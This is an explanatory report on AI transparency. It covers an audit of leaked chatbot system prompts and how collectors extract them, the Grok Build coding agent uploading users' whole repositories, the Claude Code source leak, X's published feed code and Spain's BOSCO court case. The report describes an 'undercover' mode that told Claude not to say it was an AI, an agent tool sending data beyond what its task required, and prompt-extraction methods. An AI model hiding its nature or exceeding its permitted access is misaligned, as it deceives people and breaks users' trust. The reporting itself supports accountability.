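Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 to over 30,000 characters, and the average number of protective instructions rose from 15 to 38. The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in early 2025, fell to 19% that summer and rose again to 29% by the end of the year.

Anthropic did best, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product. Venice, which advertises its chatbot as having few restrictions, was the only company with more problematic labels than protective ones. Anthropic's lead may partly reflect the length of its prompts, because the audit counts instructions and a long prompt can contain more of them. Another concern is that an Anthropic model made the first pass. Human reviewers could reject its suggestions and add their own, but they started from its list. Willison avoided this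 problem in his own project by having an OpenAI model summarise the changes to Claude's prompts, because the prompts might affect Claude's opinion of them.

### What leaked sources do to the findings

Lin and colleagues took their prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or published prompts instead of extracting any themselves. When asked how they check the prompts, the collections' maintainers said they extract a prompt several times in separate conversations, since a model that is making up its instructions is unlikely to make up the same ones twice.

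Lin and colleagues also compared the collections. Fifty of the 88 prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection, but only 22 of these matched by more than 70%, and eight were nearly identical. The researchers attribute the low matches mainly to differences in date and in how much each collector captured. Their copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, for example, had 102,000 characters, while another collection's had 237,000 because it included the full tool definitions. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison still confirms only a minority of the prompts, and even a close match could arise because one collection copied another.

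These problems affect some findings more than others. A harmful instruction in a genuine prompt is there whatever else the collector missed, so the 38.6% figure is fairly reliable for these 88 prompts. The finding that only 23.9% covered all eight dimensions is weaker, because a missing privacy rule might be in a part that nobody extracted, or the company might have trained the model to protect privacy without being told. The memory rule in the Fable 5.2 file shows that gaps can also make a company look better than it should. Lin and colleagues classed another product's instruction to use personal information "without explanation" as problematic, and Claude's instruction not to mention its memory looks like a milder version of that.

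The percentages also cannot represent the whole market. Products with well-protected prompts are less likely to be in the collections, and the 88 "products" include successive versions of the same chatbot, with six generations each of Claude, GPT and Grok.

### Certification without publication

Lin and colleagues relied on leaks for their study, but they accept that secrecy has some legitimate uses. They propose that independent auditors review prompts in confidence, rather than that companies publish them. A developer would submit its prompt before launch, and the auditors would check it against common standards on issues such as manipulation, conflicts of interest and fairness. A prompt that passed could receive a certificate, while the developer of one that failed would get a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. The public would see whether a product was certified, but not its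 prompt.

This could suit a company that would never publish its prompts, and it would help users who don't want to read 30,000 characters of instructions. It could also cover the tool descriptions and feature blocks that Anthropic withholds. But a pre-launch review covers only the prompt as it stood at launch. The Grok bot's worst week began with an update to a running service, and Anthropic added the 25-word cap to Claude Code's prompt in the same way. Auditors would have to review every change, and they would need a way to check that the model receives the text they approved. Users would also have to trust the auditors, whereas anyone with access to Claude can repeat Willison's test with the blue hedgehog.

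## Coding agents: what open, leaked and closed programs revealed

A coding agent's client is a program on the user's computer that reads and edits project files and runs commands, as directed by a model on a company's servers. It has far more access to the computer than a chat app does, so users have more reason to ask what it does with that access. They also have better ways to find out, such as recording what the client sends, searching the program file for clues and reading the source code where it is public.

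In July 2026 outsiders did all of this to Grok Build, xAI's command-line coding agent. By then xAI was part of SpaceX and had begun calling itself SpaceXAI. According to Gergely's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, many developers had just started using the tool to try a new model, Grok 4.5, and some noticed it was uploading everything in their working directories.

### Recording what Grok Build sent

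Every coding agent that uses a remote model has to send some files to the company's servers so the model can work on the code. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) measured what else that tool sent.

The main tool was mitmproxy, a free program that sits between another program and the internet and records the traffic. Grok Build encrypts its messages, which would normally make a recording unreadable. mitmproxy gets around this by setting up one encrypted connection with Grok Build and another with the company's server. It decrypts each message, saves it, encrypts it again and passes it on. Grok Build will accept this only if the computer trusts mitmproxy's certificate, the digital identity document that a server presents, so cereblab set the test Mac to trust it. Some programs accept only their maker's own certificates, but Grok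 Build did not have this restriction.

cereblab then built a test project in which every file contained a unique marker, so that a marker in the recorded traffic would identify the file it came from. One file was a .env file, where programmers commonly keep passwords and access keys, with a fake key and a fake database password inside. When Grok Build read this file, both fake secrets went to the model unaltered. They also went into an archive that the client uploaded to storage. A user who asks an agent to read a file should expect the model to receive it, and cereblab conceded this. The complaint was that Grok Build neither masked the secrets nor limited itself to sending them to the model.

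In the most telling test, cereblab hid a marked file in a real project and told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. The client still uploaded 152,102 bytes to xAI's storage address, and the server accepted them. The upload was a git bundle, a single file containing a whole repository from Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. cereblab ran Git's ordinary copying command on the captured bundle and recovered the project: 47 files, the history of four commits, and the hidden file with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

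The repository's history may matter more than its files. The Hacker News pointed out that a password a programmer committed by mistake and later deleted stays in the history, so it would have gone to xAI too.

To see whether the uploads had a size limit, cereblab ran Grok Build on a 12 GB repository of random files that the model never read. Random data can't be compressed, so the size of the upload reflects the size of the files. The client sent about 192 KB to the model in five requests. In the same session, it sent 5.10 GiB (about 5.5 GB) to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much, mostly in 73 pieces of about 75 MB. It was still uploading when cereblab stopped the recording. The uploads continued after the free account had used up its allowance of model requests, which is strong evidence that they served some purpose other than answering the user.

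The ratio is specific to this test, because it would have been smaller with a smaller repository and larger with a longer recording. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* describes the 192 KB as what the coding task required, but it is only the amount of data the model received during the session.

The 12 GB test used the default settings. For the test with the hidden file, cereblab had turned off the "Improve the model" account setting, but the whole repository still went to xAI, and the server's reply to the client still listed uploading as enabled. The setting applied to training, but a user could easily have thought it controlled whether code left the computer.

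### What the recordings could not establish

cereblab published a list of things the tests did not prove. The recordings show that xAI's servers received and accepted the code, but not that xAI trained a model on it. The 12 GB upload never ran to completion, and cereblab had not kept the logs of some smaller runs. The claim that xAI had not told users about the uploads rested on the installation script and the quick-start guide, not on a search of all its documentation.

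cereblab also did not test files that a programmer has told git to ignore, which often hold the most sensitive material. The Hacker News reported that such files stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed them, and that is how git bundles normally work. But a user called wetlink, who commented under cereblab's report, found log entries for 339 queued uploads on another machine, including some from a session in which the project folder was the user's entire home directory. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who saw Grok Build upload "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything". Few people keep their photos and password databases under version control, so Grok Build may have had a second way of collecting files that took more than the bundles did. wetlink's logs do mention compressed archives rather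 than bundles.

A traffic test can easily miss something, as an earlier mistake by cereblab shows. Its first draft concluded that the large uploads failed and that the tool then deleted them locally, because a network monitor that covered only the main Grok process had recorded less than 1 MB leaving. The proxy caught the uploads, which a separate process was handling. Some of them went straight to Google's servers, where xAI rents its storage.

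A test that records no upload is weaker evidence than one that records an upload, because it can't rule out uploads under other conditions. In cereblab's comparison with other tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it reached its usage limit before it could finish a realistic task. These results make it unlikely that the other tools routinely collected whole projects in July 2026, though they cover only the versions, accounts and tasks that cereblab tried.

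### How xAI responded

The uploads stopped on 13 July. cereblab retested the same version of the client, 0.2.93, six times and recorded no storage requests. Nothing on the test machine had changed, so xAI must have made the change on its servers. Their reply to the client now included the line "disable_codebase_upload: true". The developer Peter Dedene saw the same line for his account. Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business who had been following the upload code, also noticed that xAI had turned the uploads off remotely.

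xAI said that it never stored code from business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, and that other users could run a command called /privacy. cereblab tested the command and found that it controls whether xAI keeps data after receiving it. The client would still have sent the data. Grok Build therefore had several controls that sounded alike and did different things.

| Control | Who sets it | What it governs |
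|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model" | The user, in account settings | Training on the user's data |
| /privacy | The user, inside Grok Build | How long xAI keeps coding data |
| Upload setting in a local file | The user, on their own computer | Whether the client uploads the repository |
| Upload setting sent by the server | xAI | The same, unless a local setting overrides it |

The local upload setting was the one that worked. wetlink found that it blocked repository uploads even when other settings on the computer were configured to force them. It was also the hardest to find. cereblab had found no setting that stopped the uploads. wetlink tested the settings one by one, but at first reported that two related ones did nothing and later corrected this.

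Elon Musk promised that all user data already uploaded would be "completely and utterly deleted". He also wrote that keeping some data helps with fixing bugs. xAI has not explained why it needed whole repositories. Gergely objected that a project's history is useless for debugging and could be useful for training a model, but his final guess was that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier.

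Rivalry seems to have been part of the reason for the source release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about the uploads and hinted that Codex's code was open for anyone to inspect. Within hours Musk promised to open Grok Build too, and on 15 July xAI published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. In the announcement, xAI claimed that "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." This claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless xAI meant one of the other controls in the table.

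### What readers found in the source

Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code, excluding blank lines and comments. Only about 3% appeared to be copied from other people's code. Nobody could read that much in a day, but he had Claude Code search it and published his first findings within hours.

He found one system prompt for the main agent and another for the subagents it assigns parts of a job. The second prompt tells subagents not to reveal its contents to the user, though the release made those contents public. He also found tools that xAI had adapted from Codex and from OpenCode, another open-source agent, apparently in keeping with their licences.

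The upload code was also still there. One file contained functions for sending data to Google's cloud storage. Another contained the function that used to upload session archives, but it now always returned an error message that this upload was unavailable.

That last detail affects how easily xAI could resume the uploads. Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026) says that in theory xAI could turn them back on without updating the client. The Hacker News reached the same conclusion from an analysis of build 0.2.99, in which only the server's setting kept the upload code from running. But if a function can only return an error, no server setting can make it upload, and xAI would have to ship a new version. The published code was thus probably somewhat safer than that build, at least for session archives. That protection may not last long, since Grok Build updates itself by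 default.

xAI published the code as a single commit with no history, so readers couldn't see when the upload feature arrived, how it had changed, or what xAI had removed before publication. The release was also plainly rushed, which further limited what readers could learn from it. Elliot Arledge, an engineer whom Gergely quotes, found that the project's automated tests would not compile and gave more than 190 errors, because xAI uses a different build system internally. After he fixed this, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. He asked whether anyone at the company had tried running the code before publishing it.

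### What source code cannot settle

The released code runs on users' computers, so reading it would not reveal whether xAI has deleted the uploaded repositories from its own storage, as Musk promised. Even inspecting that storage would not rule out backups or copies that staff had made elsewhere. Axios listed other unknowns, including how long xAI had kept the data and whether anyone had opened it. Users were advised to assume that every password and key Grok Build could have sent was compromised, and to replace them all.

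The source code shows that the client fetches the server-side switch's setting from xAI and what the client does with each possible value, but it doesn't show the current value, which is on xAI's servers. xAI can change that value at any time, or set it differently for different accounts, without changing the source code. A user can record the traffic again, as cereblab did, but this reveals the setting for only one account at one moment.

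Users also can't easily tell whether the program they download comes from the published source. Apple has built a system for proving this about its AI servers, but xAI offered nothing similar with Grok Build.

An open licence lets users avoid both problems by compiling the program themselves. If they remove the upload functions from the source first, they don't have to trust xAI's switch or its download. Within days, another commenter under cereblab's report was advertising such a version, called "Gork Build". xAI also pointed out that people could run the client with their own model. Those who keep using xAI's model will still send the company every file the agent reads, and the source doesn't show what happens to those files afterwards.

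### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's source code, but accidentally released it on 31 March 2026. Because of a packaging error, that day's release included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program users install to the original code. Outsiders used it to recover about 512,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no customer data or passwords.

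Readers learned how Claude Code organises its work, what instructions it gives the model, and which features Anthropic had built but not released, such as an agent that keeps running in the background. The most awkward find was an "undercover" mode for Anthropic staff working on public projects, which told Claude not to mention in its contributions that it was an AI. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this mode by using the product, since it was not meant for them.

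The leak harmed Anthropic more than it harmed users directly. Competitors could study the design of a leading product, and the code spread faster than the company could remove it. Its takedown requests to GitHub briefly disabled thousands of repositories, including many that did not infringe. The leak also harmed some users indirectly, because criminals offered fake copies that contained malware.

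Having the code did not make the program's faults obvious. The leaked version of Claude Code probably contained a bug that made the program forgetful. Anthropic had shipped the bug five days before the leak and had not yet noticed it.

OpenAI deliberately publishes the code of its Codex client. By Willison's count it has 950,933 lines, more than Grok Build. Outsiders can study its prompts and tools, and xAI's engineers evidently did, since they adapted at least four of the tools for a competing product, as OpenAI's licence allows. The openness doesn't seem to have harmed users.

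Gergely argues that OpenAI could not have hidden an upload feature like Grok Build's in Codex, because people would have seen it in the source. This is probably right if somebody reads each new version and OpenAI builds the program people install from the code it publishes. cereblab's recordings strengthen the case, since they come from the running program. cereblab also found no bulk upload from Claude Code, whose source was supposed to be secret, so closed source did not imply that a company was collecting whole repositories. Grok Build was closed source too, but a free proxy and some marked files were enough to discover its uploads. The name of the storage bucket that received them even appeared in plain text inside the program file.

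Source code is more useful for questions that a few test runs can't answer. If Grok Build had been open from the start, a reader could have looked up which files it collected and which settings stopped the collection, instead of inferring this from traffic and logs.

### The data leak of November 2026

In November security researchers reported that a different product, also called "Grok Build", had exposed private data. xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026) describes this product as a feature of the Grok website and apps that builds a small web application from a description in a chat and publishes it at its own grok.me address. xAI introduced it in July for its most expensive plan and opened it to everyone on 19 August.

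The security firm Claroc searched for these applications. Their addresses are hard to guess because they usually contain four random words. But computers look up an address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, before visiting it, and some services record the names looked up. Le Monde Informatique's *Grok Build : plus de 35 000 applications IA accessibles sans authentification* (2026) reports that Claroc collected 43,601 names from such records. Of the 37,571 applications still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login.

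Most of the open Grok-built apps were games, calculators and the like. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) gives Claroc's estimate that between 650 and 800 held private data, including a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. Staff at X and at xAI, which by then called itself SpaceXSI, had made 24 of the open apps, including a sales map covering 594 accounts.

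The main cause was a default setting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Grok Build*, explains that users who published an application could open it to anyone with the link, to invited people or only to themselves. In the paid account that Claroc tested, xAI had preselected "Anyone with the link". xAI replied that applications stay private until their creators publish them, which takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc answered that the extra steps offer no protection if the last one has the public option preselected. The equivalent feature in ChatGPT was private by default when Claroc tried it. Claroc sells security services for AI-built applications, so it has an interest in the story, but it described its method openly and others can easily check the preselected option.

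The source code that xAI had released in July seems to have played no part in the discovery. That code is for the command-line agent, but the faulty default was on the publishing screen of a web service. Claroc needed only a list of addresses and a browser. The readable code of users' applications did help with one detail, that a timesheet application sent 18 passwords in plain text to the browser of anyone who opened it.

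Claroc also had Grok build two test applications with invented data. One was a customer list for a sales team of four, which Grok put behind a Google login. But the application added anyone with a Google account to the team before checking whether they belonged, so a stranger could read, change or delete the records. A safer sharing option would not have fixed that mistake in the code.

Claroc told the company about the problem on 8 and 9 November and published its findings on 10 November. The company took down the 24 applications its own people had made. As of 12 November it had not announced a new default, and Claroc was contacting the other affected organisations itself.

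## X's published recommendation code

The source code of Grok Build is for a program that runs on the user's own computer. X has also published code that runs on its servers and selects which posts people see. This code fills the default "For You" timeline, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. Users can switch to a "Following" timeline, which leaves out the other accounts.

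### Five releases in three years

Twitter, as X was then called, put the first version of its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. The release contained the code for gathering and ranking posts and for training the ranking models, but not the trained models or their data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that releasing the models and data would have violated users' privacy. Twitter also held back most of the training code for the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it worried that people would game them.

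Musk promised to keep the code current. X posted a newer version in 2025, although Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that X never updated it. In January 2026 Musk announced a replacement. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that he promised to publish all the code within seven days and to post new releases every month, with notes explaining the changes. X published the new system on 20 January. By mid-May, its introductory file, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), listed one update, whereas a monthly schedule would have produced three.

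| Release | What X published | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking and training code, with the scoring formula in a separate file | Trained models, data, most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts |
| 2025 | A newer version of the same system | Live settings, the user database, the servers that run the models |
| January 2026 | A new system built around one learned model | The numbers in the scoring formula, the trained model |
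| May 2026 | A small model that anyone can run, content classifiers, ad placement | The numbers in the formula, the full-size model |
| August 2026 | The numbers in the formula, the rules for hiding posts | The full-size model, the classifiers' prompts, some cutoffs |

### How the feed picks 35 posts

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August 2026 code, follows a request that starts when a user opens the app. The system looks up what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared, and gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across all of X, which represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and picks the closest matches. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

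A model called Phoenix next predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of about sixty actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a number for that action and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + …

X calls these multipliers weights, but they are settings its engineers can edit, unlike the weights a model learns in training. Scoring weights are positive for actions X wants to encourage and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

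Several hand-written rules then adjust the scores. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. The system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts so that it can still show 35 after removing any that break the visibility rules.

### Two posts under the 2023 formula

The 2023 system used the same kind of sum. Twitter changed the scoring weights often and stored them outside the code, so it published them in a separate file. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, took a reply to be worth 27 retweets. The revised list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* puts it at 13.5, so Twitter had apparently halved the weight soon after publishing it.

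Suppose a user follows two people. One has posted a photo of a new puppy, and the other has posted that cyclists should pay road tax. The probabilities below are invented. The scoring weights come from the revised list, except for the last two, which come from Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

| Action | Weight | Puppy: chance | Puppy: points | Road tax: chance | Road tax: points |
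|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 | 1% | 0.120 | 2% | 0.240 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.2% | 0.150 | 1% | 0.750 |
| Report | about −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.369 |
| **Total** | | | **0.515** | | **1.456** |

The road-tax post scores much higher, although the user is almost seven times as likely to like the puppy post. Most of the road-tax post's points come from the replies it would provoke.

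The August 2026 scoring weights might reverse the order, putting the puppy post above the road-tax post. A like still counts 0.5, but a reply counts only 5 and a report −234. On those three actions alone, the puppy post scores 0.150 and the road-tax post 0.081, compared with 0.235 and 0.456 under the 2023 weights. The comparison is partial because the new system scores many other actions and its model would predict different probabilities. The new code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, which could help either post.

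People have often misread these numbers. In 2023 some users spread the claim, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, that a like gave a post a 30x boost and a reply only 1x, nearly the reverse of the feed's formula. The formula uses the chance that the person looking at the feed will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. Since reports are rare, their weight has to be large to have any effect. In 2026 others missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a long comment to the code to explain how the weights work.

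### What the learned model hides

The 2023 system relied on hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are facts about users, authors and posts that engineers had chosen to compute. Readers could see these features in the code and object to them. They found that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. They also found labels called "author_is_elon", "author_is_republican" and "author_is_democrat", which caused an outcry, although a label can exist just to collect statistics.

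X says of the new system, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, and X adapted it from the published code of an early Grok model. It learns from users' past behaviour what makes them likely to respond. The code will not show whether it has learned to favour angry posts or one political party. Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, raised this objection in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, arguing that preferences once visible in the source code were now built into the model. He also believes the model gives X a right-wing slant by rewarding outrage, but nobody can confirm or rule this out from the code.

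The invented posts show how much the ranking depends on the model, even when the code and scoring weights stay the same. Suppose a different model predicts only a 1% chance that the user will reply to the road-tax post, and a 0.2% chance of a reply that the author engages with. The post's total under the 2023 weights falls from 1.456 to 0.181, and the puppy post comes first.

This was already a problem in 2023, when Twitter also kept its trained models private, but readers could then see which facts went into the prediction. With Phoenix, they can see only that a user's history goes in and probabilities come out. The hand-written part around the model is clear from the 2026 code, and there is more of it than X's statement suggests. It includes the discount for strangers, a boost for some posts by small accounts, and a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections.

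The small Phoenix model that X released in May lets people run the whole process on a sample of sports posts. It has two layers and takes up about 3 GB. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, calls it a toy and guesses that the production model is at least ten times larger in every dimension. The small model is useful for checking how the parts fit together, but its ranking of the puppy post and the road-tax post would be weak evidence of how X ranks them.

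### What readers of the code found

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) traced a single post through the 2025 version of the code. It tied every claim to particular lines in one dated copy, which a public archive preserves, so anyone can check the claims even if X changes or deletes the original. The audit found that the code often contains only a default value, while X sets the real value as the system runs and can give different groups of users different ones. A reader may therefore understand a rule and still not know whether it applies to anyone. Grok Build's upload setting had the same problem.

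Clayton Bax, a South African blogger, read the part of the August release that deals with spam in replies. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a language model picks out replies that look like coordinated spam, and ordinary code then checks its choices and throws out doubtful ones. A reply that fails gets a score of zero and a label that can limit who sees it.

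Bax also found exemptions that X had not mentioned in its announcement. The system doesn't look for this kind of spam in threads started by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts that have a high internal reputation score or the grey badge that X gives to governments and official bodies. These rules would be very hard to discover from outside, because a researcher would need a large sample of spam and would have to guess which accounts to compare.

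X left out the language model's instructions to make the system harder to game, according to a comment in the code. The concern is reasonable, since a spammer could use them to write replies that the model would miss. But spammers can already see from the published exemptions which threads the system ignores. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and similar guides to the 2023 code also offered ranking advice long before the August release. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, says that some of the new parameters explain X's oddities better than years of guesswork by marketers. Narayanan argues that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, though he doubted that Twitter still had enough engineers to do so.

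Other omissions make the rules harder to interpret. According to Social Media Today, X's feed now runs on xAI's servers, which outsiders cannot inspect. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, reports that X replaced several cutoffs for severe content with the dummy value 9.99. Readers can see that posts above some level of severity disappear, but not what that level is.

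### What measuring the feed found

Researchers can also study the feed without seeing its code. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment in which Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because assignment was random, any later difference between the groups was probably due to the feed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and fewer by traditional news outlets. Moving people onto it affected their political attitudes, but moving people off it had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. This may be because they kept following the accounts it had introduced to them.

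Nobody outside the company could have predicted this result from the code that Twitter had published that March, because they could not run the models. The experiment could not show which part of the system favoured conservative posts, or whether anyone at Twitter had intended it. It also measured the 2023 system, so its results may not apply to Phoenix.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and then scored the posts in each person's Following and For You feeds against the same values. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the For You feed if they clashed with the user's values than if they matched them.

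The published formula suggests why, since a reply has always counted for much more than a like, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. The formula and the comparison of feeds are more convincing together than either would be alone, because only the formula shows that X rewards replies, and it doesn't show whom users reply to. They still don't prove the explanation, because the study did not change the reply weight to see what would happen, which only X can do.

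### Why X published it, and whether it was for show

X says it published the code so that users can check whether it is holding back their posts and whether the system is fair. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports this from the August announcement, which came with a tool that shows users labels that may limit the visibility of their account or posts. *Auf GitHub* (Pensler) reports that the tool is open to people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. The tool is more useful than the code to a user who suspects that X is hiding a post, because it can show a label on that post, while the code gives only the rules. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code.

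Critics have heard similar promises since 2023, and Hutchinson compared the latest ones to Groundhog Day. The charge that X's openness is for show was strong in January 2026, when X published its system without the learned model or the numbers in the scoring formula, both of which the system depends on. The charge has been weaker since August, because X has now released many of the settings that Narayanan argued in 2023 were the most important things for a platform to publish, including the signals it uses and how it defines engagement. The code is also still being changed, unlike Grok's published prompts, and xAI's GitHub page showed a change to the code's repository on 10 September.

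Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. On 15 July, Musk promised to release X's entire codebase after a security review and to let third parties check that the running system matches it. The August release covered only the For You feed. X let some unnamed academics see that code before its release, but they would have needed access to the servers to check that it matched the running system.

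## Court battles over government decision software

Nobody could make X publish more than it chose to. Governments have less freedom because information laws let citizens demand official records, and courts can enforce those demands. In Spain, the foundation Civio, which monitors public institutions, spent seven years seeking the source code of BOSCO under such a law. BOSCO is a program that decides who gets a discount on their electricity bill.

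### How BOSCO decides

The discount, known as the *bono social*, is 35% for consumers the law considers vulnerable and 50% for the severely vulnerable. People can qualify if their income is below a threshold that depends on household size and circumstances such as disability. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

People apply through an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program checks them against government databases and reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. The company must follow this result. BOSCO gives a reason only when it could not check, so rejected applicants do not learn which condition they failed.

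BOSCO has no learned model. Its programmers translated written rules into code, so someone who knows the rules can compare the two. Suppose the program contained this invented fragment:

    if income < threshold: grant discount
    otherwise: refuse discount

A reader would see, without needing test data or statistics, that it rejects pensioners on the minimum pension whose household income is above the threshold, although the law entitles them to the discount.

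Civio had reason to suspect such a mistake. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free-software campaign group FSFE, describes a retired widow who applied on the basis of her income. Her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was too high, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also told the courts that the program asked large families for a consent form that the law did not require.

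The number of people affected is unclear. After existing recipients had to reapply through BOSCO, about 1.5 million people got the discount, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. Software errors probably explain only part of the gap. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) also blames the complicated application process and the lack of information about why people were rejected.

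### The refusals

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the software's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, and Civio complained to Spain's freedom-of-information authority, the Council of Transparency and Good Governance. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The Council's summary, *128. Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, gives copyright as the reason for the exception.

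The ministry then handed over two documents. One described what the program does and how, and the other listed typical applicants and how BOSCO should respond to each. A court ruled in December 2021 that these were enough to show how the system worked and that it worked correctly. But the documents could show only what the ministry intended BOSCO to do, and Civio suspected the program did something else.

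The National Court also refused in April 2024, mainly on copyright and security grounds. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) reproduces that court's reasoning, which relied on a report by the official whose department ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and that antivirus programs and security patches would not stop such an attack. The ministry's staff might not notice it either. The attacker could then read or change records of people's income, their disabilities, or their status as victims of gender violence. The attacker might also get into other databases, send fraudulent messages in the ministry's name, or use its computers to mine cryptocurrency.

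The government's lawyers also argued that nobody needed the code to get justice. They said BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and a rejected applicant could still prove to a court that she met the legal conditions. This is a fair point for applicants who know the rules and have time to complain, but the right to go to court does little for people who assume that the computer was right.

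### How the Supreme Court weighed copyright

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025, although it rejected one of Civio's main arguments. Spanish copyright law does not protect laws or official decisions, and Civio had argued that BOSCO's code was in effect a law translated into a programming language. The court held that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program and that the state owned the copyright.

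Spain's transparency law allows officials to withhold information only when doing so is justified and proportionate, so the court still had to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest in it.

In favor of disclosure, the court gave weight to the discount's purpose of protecting poor households and to the way BOSCO works. Spanish authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and the court said that when a program decides automatically, those reasons lie in the parameters of its code. It also noted that no independent authority checked such programs, so citizens had few other ways to find errors.

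The harm to the state seemed small by comparison. Copyright lets authors recover their investment and encourages them to create more, but the state had made BOSCO because electricity law required it to, and was not selling it or competing with anyone. The court added that the ministry could limit any misuse by forbidding Civio to pass the code on or making it sign a confidentiality undertaking.

This reasoning would be much weaker against a private company, which may have invested its own money and have real competitors. A Spanish authority that had bought its software could not refuse on that ground alone, because the court would still have to weigh the interests, but the outcome would be harder to predict.

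### How it weighed security

The Supreme Court had to accept the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried a security risk, but it could review whether that risk justified secrecy. It found that the National Court had not weighed the risk against any other consideration.

The government's evidence included a report by Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which said that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The court reasoned that if this were enough to justify a refusal, no authority would ever have to release any code, and that parliament had not written such an exception into the law.

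The court also said that openness can improve security, because officials take more care with code that others will read, and outside readers can find flaws early. Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. A similar argument can be made against companies that hide their system prompts on security grounds.

On privacy, the court noted that BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data. An attacker might use the code to reach the data, but the court treated that as part of the security risk, not a separate reason for refusal. It considered this risk poorly specified and limited to one narrow program. The government's lawyers had tried to play down BOSCO's importance by calling it merely auxiliary, which ended up helping Civio.

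The judgment is probably weakest on the specific dangers in the ministry's report, which the court weighed against the general benefits of openness without discussing them one by one. Civio had offered a way to avoid most of these dangers. If the court would not grant access to the whole program, Civio asked for only the part that makes the decision. That part should contain the income thresholds and the exempt groups, and would probably be far less useful to an attacker than the code that connects to the tax agency. The government replied that its objections covered the entire program, and the court granted access to all of it.

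### What Civio has received

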